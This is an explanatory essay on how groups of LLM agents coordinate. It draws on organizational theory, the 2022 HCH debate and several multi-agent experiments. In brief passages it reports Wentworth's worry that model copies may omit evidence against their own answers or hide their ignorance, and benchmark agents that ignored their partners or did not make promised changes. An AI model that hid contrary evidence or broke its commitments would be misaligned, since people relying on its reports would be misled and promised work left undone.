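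The researchers recorded more than 1.5 million steps in which agents delegated part of a task, revised a statement, contradicted one, or merged several into one. They traced each step to the statement that started that line of work. In a typical line of work, merges made up 19 percent of the steps, while delegations and contradictions together made up 51 percent. In the largest 1 percent of lines of work, merges made up only 8 percent, while delegations and contradictions made up 79 percent. Planning in a mesh produced the largest bursts of activity.

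Runs with a moderate amount of activity succeeded most often. Success fell sharply when activity became very intense, and 68 percent of the most intense runs failed. The failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Hard tasks may cause both contradictions and failure, so this correlation alone doesn't show that too little merging caused the failures.

Venkatesh and Cui therefore tried an intervention. The system required a merge whenever

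*a* × *t*^β − *M* > δ,

where *t* is the number of steps in a line of work since its last forced merge, *M* is the number of merges in that stretch, and *a*, β and δ are constants estimated from earlier runs. The first term estimates how much disagreement has built up. When the difference exceeded the threshold, the system collected the latest statement from every open branch, combined them into one and sent the result to the agents involved.

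Success rates rose in every combination of network and task. The largest gain was 12.3 percent of the original success rate, for planning in densely connected networks, and the smallest was 2.1 percent, for question answering in a chain. This is much better evidence that the groups had merged too little. It also suggests that designers who add side channels should decide who will combine the results. In a strict tree this is already settled, because every parent has to combine its children's answers into one.

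Each network's gain is measured against its own baseline, so these results don't show whether a mesh with forced merges would beat a tree. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are far weaker than current ones and may be worse at recognizing when to end an argument.

Activity also became concentrated among a few agents. The busiest tenth did 17 percent of the work in groups of eight and 29 percent in groups of 512, although all the agents started with the same abilities. Agents tended to return to statements that had already attracted attention, so early contributors to a popular discussion remained central. Popularity in a group of identical agents may therefore reflect little more than an early start, whereas the experts in Blau's agency were consulted because they knew more than their colleagues.

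### What builders have chosen

Many coding assistants are close to strict trees. Orogat and colleagues describe Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and OpenHands as systems in which a main agent creates subagents, gives them tasks and receives their results. The agents communicate in no other way, and the assistant's developers fix most of the process in advance.

Claude Code only partly fits that description, because it also offers agent teams, whose members can message each other directly. Developers can choose between these teams and subagents that report to their parent. Offering both makes sense if only some tasks benefit from conversation between agents.

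Developers who build their own systems can choose from frameworks with different rules. Orogat and colleagues compare three of them:

- In LangGraph, the developer draws the permitted links before the work starts.
- In CrewAI, agents have roles and hand tasks to each other as they go.
- In Concordia, a "game master" stands between the agents and decides what happens as a result of each action.

LangGraph comes closest to Fayol's bridge, since a designer can authorize particular links and leave out the rest. The AgentsNet researchers had to add support for repeated conversations between peers over whatever network a developer chooses, because none of the frameworks they examined had it built in.

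Fixing the links between agents in advance can also greatly reduce the text sent to the model. Orogat and colleagues had LangGraph and CrewAI plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500, using the same model, tools, and four roles: a planner and specialists for flights, hotels, and the budget. LangGraph called the model four times and sent it 138 tokens, while CrewAI made seven calls and sent 2,677 tokens. Part of the difference comes from how CrewAI handles tools, so the example doesn't show how many extra tokens come from letting agents decide whom to involve.

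In the 2025 article *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such groups. It said that agents working in parallel make conflicting decisions because they can't see the reasoning behind each other's choices, while a single agent that does the work in order can see everything done so far. By this argument, A1 and A2 shouldn't need a side channel, because one agent should both list the cancellations and count them.

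Kim and colleagues' results give that argument considerable support. A single agent did at least about as well as the tree on five of the six sets of tasks. Their most robust finding is that extra agents help little or do harm once a single agent can complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more kinds of work. But the advice is too sweeping for tasks like financial analysis, where the tree raised the success rate by 81 percent. A single agent also can't do a job that is too large for it to consider all at once, and question trees are meant for such jobs.

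### Which kinds of work benefit

The case for side channels is weakest when the parts of a task are separate, as in financial analysis. It is also weak when workers vote on the same question. Talking may improve their individual answers, but the group's answer changes little and their errors become more alike.

In principle, side channels should help most with steps that depend closely on each other, and Plancraft is the only set of tasks where they clearly raised the tree's average score. But the single agent scored much higher, which suggests that short tasks like those of A1 and A2 are better given to one worker. P1 should consider a side channel only if the combined task would take more than 15 minutes. A3 and B1 work for different parents on questions that nobody would naturally combine. A single authorized link between two such workers is the side channel with the strongest case, but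 none of these experiments tested one.

When a group has to agree on something, open communication helps most if nobody is in charge. The six workers in the bus example have parents who can settle matters such as the date format.

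## Do findings about people apply to copies of one model?

Most of the evidence that workers need to talk to their peers comes from studies of people, and some of their reasons have little to do with the work. The agents Blau studied took questions to each other instead of to their supervisor partly because the supervisor rated them. A copy of a language model has no promotion at stake, but it can still lack a fact that another copy has just found and that their shared training can't supply.

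### Seven things informal ties do

| What informal ties do for people | Do copies of one model need this? |
|---|---|
| Let them hide ignorance from the boss | Hardly, since copies have no careers |
| Build trust | Partly: copies can share a goal, but any of them can still be wrong |
| Give a sense of belonging | No, as far as the work is concerned |
| Show who knows what | Partly: copies have the same general knowledge, but each has read different material |
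| Pass on skill | Hardly, except for tricks a copy has picked up during the task |
| Get around a badly drawn chart | Yes, because a parent can divide a question badly whoever the workers are |
| Share local facts | Yes |

Suppose A2 doesn't know whether transport statistics usually count a bus that turned back halfway as a cancellation. Asking A1 is unlikely to help, because A1 had the same training and probably has the same gap. In the sales office that Sandvik and colleagues studied, agents learned most from a partner who sold more than they did, but no copy of a model is a better seller than the others. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents built on the same model give highly correlated outputs, so adding more of them soon stops helping. The study also estimates how many independent sources a group is equivalent to. On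 one benchmark, the group with the lowest estimate, 1.20, answered 81.3 percent of questions correctly by voting, and the group with the highest, 1.52, answered 87.5 percent.

Asking A1 what it has just read is different, because A1 may have noticed something A2 can't work out from its training, for example that the bus company's log lists such buses separately.

Being alike may even make a bad division of work harder to repair. If P1 doesn't realize that a date can be read two ways, A2 may miss it for the same reason. A human clerk who had worked abroad might have asked which reading was meant.

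### Is a shared goal enough?

In 2022, three writers on AI safety debated how many of the problems of human organizations would carry over to a tree of copies. John Wentworth, in a deliberately one-sided post, compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He thought most bureaucrats were decent people who tried to help, and that their organizations struggled anyway because coordination is hard.

Wei Dai replied that Wentworth was relying too much on intuitions about human institutions. Economic theories of why firms exist and why markets fail assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, Dai argued, most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist. Copies that want the same thing might therefore avoid most of that inefficiency.

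Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal and didn't compete for credit, and that they still had plenty of coordination problems. He had also read the research on firms, and concluded that information mattered at least as much as incentives. A price, for instance, shows how scarce something is, which is useful even if nobody is selfish.

Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. They then negotiated less because they no longer had to explain how much an outing mattered to them.

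Dai accepted that it takes work to find out the burden an action places on someone else, but he asked why HCH's unlimited free labor and a shared goal would not be enough. This is a good question about effort, but extra labor doesn't solve A2's problem, because more workers who see only the list of dates know no more about its format than A2 does.

An engineer in the same discussion gave a more specific reason to expect trouble. In the ten-person design teams he had worked in, people had to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding of the project overlapped heavily. Sometimes the best answer to a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm. He thought such a project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it. His experience supports sideways talk, but it also supports Cognition's advice to give the whole job to one agent.

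Rohin Shah was more hopeful about copies. He expected them to have less office politics and pointed out that a designer can work out an elaborate protocol once and reuse it for every copy, whereas a company has to teach each employee separately. Wentworth accepted this argument and added that if protocols were the reason HCH would work better than existing institutions, they should be more central to the proposals, and researchers should be testing them on people.

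The saving is large but not total, because every copy has to read the protocol unless training builds it into the model. If a million workers each read a 500-word protocol, they read 500 million words in total, and each has less of its 15 minutes left for the question.

Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about what the copies would be like. Wentworth expected a model trained to imitate people to pick up their habits, including a reflex to leave out evidence against their own answers. That would help doubtful claims rise through the tree, as in his example of the persuasive message. Shah imagined a model that simply tries to do its task, though he thought training such a model was the hard part. If Wentworth is right, the first row of the table needs a correction, because a copy might hide its ignorance even with nothing to gain.

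Even Shah wrote that a difficult puzzle would be hard to explain to a copy of himself, and much harder to explain to someone else. Before Ought's relay experiment, he predicted that one such puzzle would take more than 50 times as much work as it would take him alone.

### A team with nothing to fight over

Economists had already studied organizations without conflict. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Marschak proposed starting with the team, a particularly simple form of organization. Marschak and Radner developed the idea into a full theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Members of a team have the same interests and beliefs, so nobody has a reason to lie or shirk. They still have to decide who should learn what, because gathering, sending and using information takes effort. Telling everybody everything would be wasteful, since most members would never need most of it.

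Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, applied the theory to a team with one resource manager and many processes, each with its own manager. They compared two patterns of communication. In the first, the resource manager has full information, but each process manager knows only local conditions. In the second, everyone has full information. The first pattern resembles a strict tree, in which the parent hears from all its children and each child sees only its own question.

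Team theory is a partial answer to Dai's argument. Removing conflict removes the problem of incentives but not the problem of communication. The theory alone can't establish how large the communication problem is in a particular case, because that depends on what the members already know about each other's situation.

### Two choices and two coins

Suppose A1 and A2 are copies with the same instructions, and each has to choose a date format without hearing from the other. If each independently writes the day first with probability *p*, they choose the same format with probability

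*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

When *p* is 1, they always agree and a message would add nothing. When *p* is 0.5, they agree only half the time.

Suppose two copies of a model each flip a fair coin that the other can't see, and each has to report whether the coins match. Without a message, each is right half the time, however alike they are. If both always report a match, they always agree but are still wrong half the time. Once they have told each other their results, both are always right.

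In other cases, being alike does harm. Exactly one of B2 and B3 should count the mechanics' wages, so they must choose differently. If each counts the wages with probability *p* and neither can see the other's question, the probability that exactly one does is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half.

| How often a copy makes its usual choice | Success when both need the same choice | Success when they need different choices | Success with two hidden coins |
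|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 50% |

Carlini's 16 agents had the problem in the third column when they all fixed the same bug in their compiler. B2 and B3 may do better than the table suggests because they have different questions. If the model has learned that wages always belong under staff costs, B3 will count them and B2 will leave them out.

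The coins also show when a message is worth sending. Suppose a correct report earns ten points and receiving a message deducts one. With fair coins, a message raises the expected score by five points before the deduction, so it is worth sending. If both workers know that each coin lands heads 95 percent of the time, each can guess heads for the other's coin and be right 95 percent of the time. A message then adds only half a point before the deduction, so the workers should stay silent. Shared training can replace a message to the extent that it lets one copy predict what another has found.

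This supports communication, but not necessarily side channels. If only P1 needs to know whether the coins match, two ordinary reports are enough. If A1 and A2 both need to know, they can exchange two messages directly or four through P1.

### Do copies agree on a format by themselves?

Findings about people often apply to copies of one model when one option stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, players scored only if they chose the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often matched each other at least as well as people did. Models from the same family matched more often than models from a mixture of families, but the families included different versions and sizes, so the test did not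 isolate exact copies.

The models did worse on some questions that are easy for people. One offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People mostly chose money, and two people picked at random would have matched about 87 percent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would have matched about 54 percent of the time.

More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote long justifications and then took the first option on the list. Two copies that both did this could still disagree if their lists were in different orders. They could also disagree on date formats, since A1 might write the day first after seeing British spellings in the company's log, which A2 never sees.

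A short instruction sometimes made matching answers much more likely. People choosing between five times of the week usually picked Saturday night, while the models were split between two answers. When Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham and should choose accordingly, the chance of a match rose to about 95 percent. P1 could similarly name a format in both questions.

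When no option stands out, copies agree no more often than chance. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,000 times to choose one of ten letters, listed in shuffled order, with no memory of its earlier choices. It chose each letter about equally often, so two isolated copies would match about one time in ten. In the map experiment by He and colleagues, by contrast, isolated copies almost always chose the exact center.

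Copies can build a convention if they meet repeatedly. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which agents played a "naming game" in pairs and scored when they chose the same name. Whole groups settled on one name. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing patterns from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers responded that groups favored certain names even when individual agents had shown no preference.

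The designer of a question tree doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a habit from training would save a message just as well as a new convention would. More importantly, these groups reached agreement by interacting, which siblings in a strict tree cannot do.

Even repeated contact may produce several conventions instead of one. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents in networks where each had three neighbors, and ran 432 games of 1,600 rounds each. In each round, two neighbors chose a letter and learned whether they had matched. By the end, neighbors matched in 85 to nearly 100 percent of rounds, depending on the network type and how many rounds the agents could remember. But different parts of a network often kept different letters, especially where an agent's neighbors were also linked to each other. Agents that connected separate clusters matched less often than others because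 they received conflicting signals.

The researchers also showed 240 of the agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as the original model in 95.4 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2 percent. Different models with the same history agreed far more often than copies of one model with no history. On this task, what the agents had seen mattered much more than whether they were copies.

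### Two programmers who have never met

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 separate requests to change the same program, and neither copy knew about the other. In 70 pairs of requests, the two changes had to fit together. They could fail to fit if, for example, one copy wrote a function that returned a list while the other expected a dictionary, a different way of storing data. In another 85 pairs, both copies had to change the same piece of code, and the obvious solutions clashed.

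| Setup | Changes that must fit together | Changes that clash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two copies, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

The copies made compatible choices surprisingly often when their changes only had to fit together, perhaps because both could read the existing code. But they did much worse than one agent that knew both requests, and they rarely reconciled requests that clashed.

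Telling the copies about each other did not help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but some read their messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. *AECP* (2026) reports similar findings from CooperBench, another test of coding agents. Some agents ignored what their partner had told them, and some failed to make changes they had promised. None of these failures requires a conflict of interest. They count against both Dai's hope that a shared goal would remove most of the trouble and the idea that opening a side channel is enough. However, the two copies had no parent, and a parent that knew both requests could have told them how to fit their changes together.

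### Facts that nobody mentions

People in groups tend to discuss what they all know and leave out what only one of them knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether language models do the same. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they share make two places look better than North Hill, the right choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, for example that a dam upstream is about to release water. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

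Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. On the three tasks that people also tried, the pattern was similar:

| | Alone, with some of the facts | After discussion | Alone, with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

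The copies had no careers to protect and were free to talk, yet they agreed too early on what they all knew. This supports Wentworth's view that shared goals don't guarantee good communication. But the size of the problem varied widely, and groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1 percent. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The remedies support Shah. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups succeeded 3.7 percent of the time in ordinary discussion. When the system added everything each agent knew to that agent's first message, they succeeded 92.6 percent of the time, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Li and colleagues then tried a protocol that didn't tell the agents their information differed. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summed up the evidence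 and voted. The success rate rose to 80 percent.

A strict tree could use much the same remedy. P1 could require each child to return its answer along with any assumptions it made and anything unexpected in its data. A1 would then report the date format without having to infer that A2 needed it, and P1 could pass it on. The designer would have to write that instruction only once, and it would apply to every worker in the tree.
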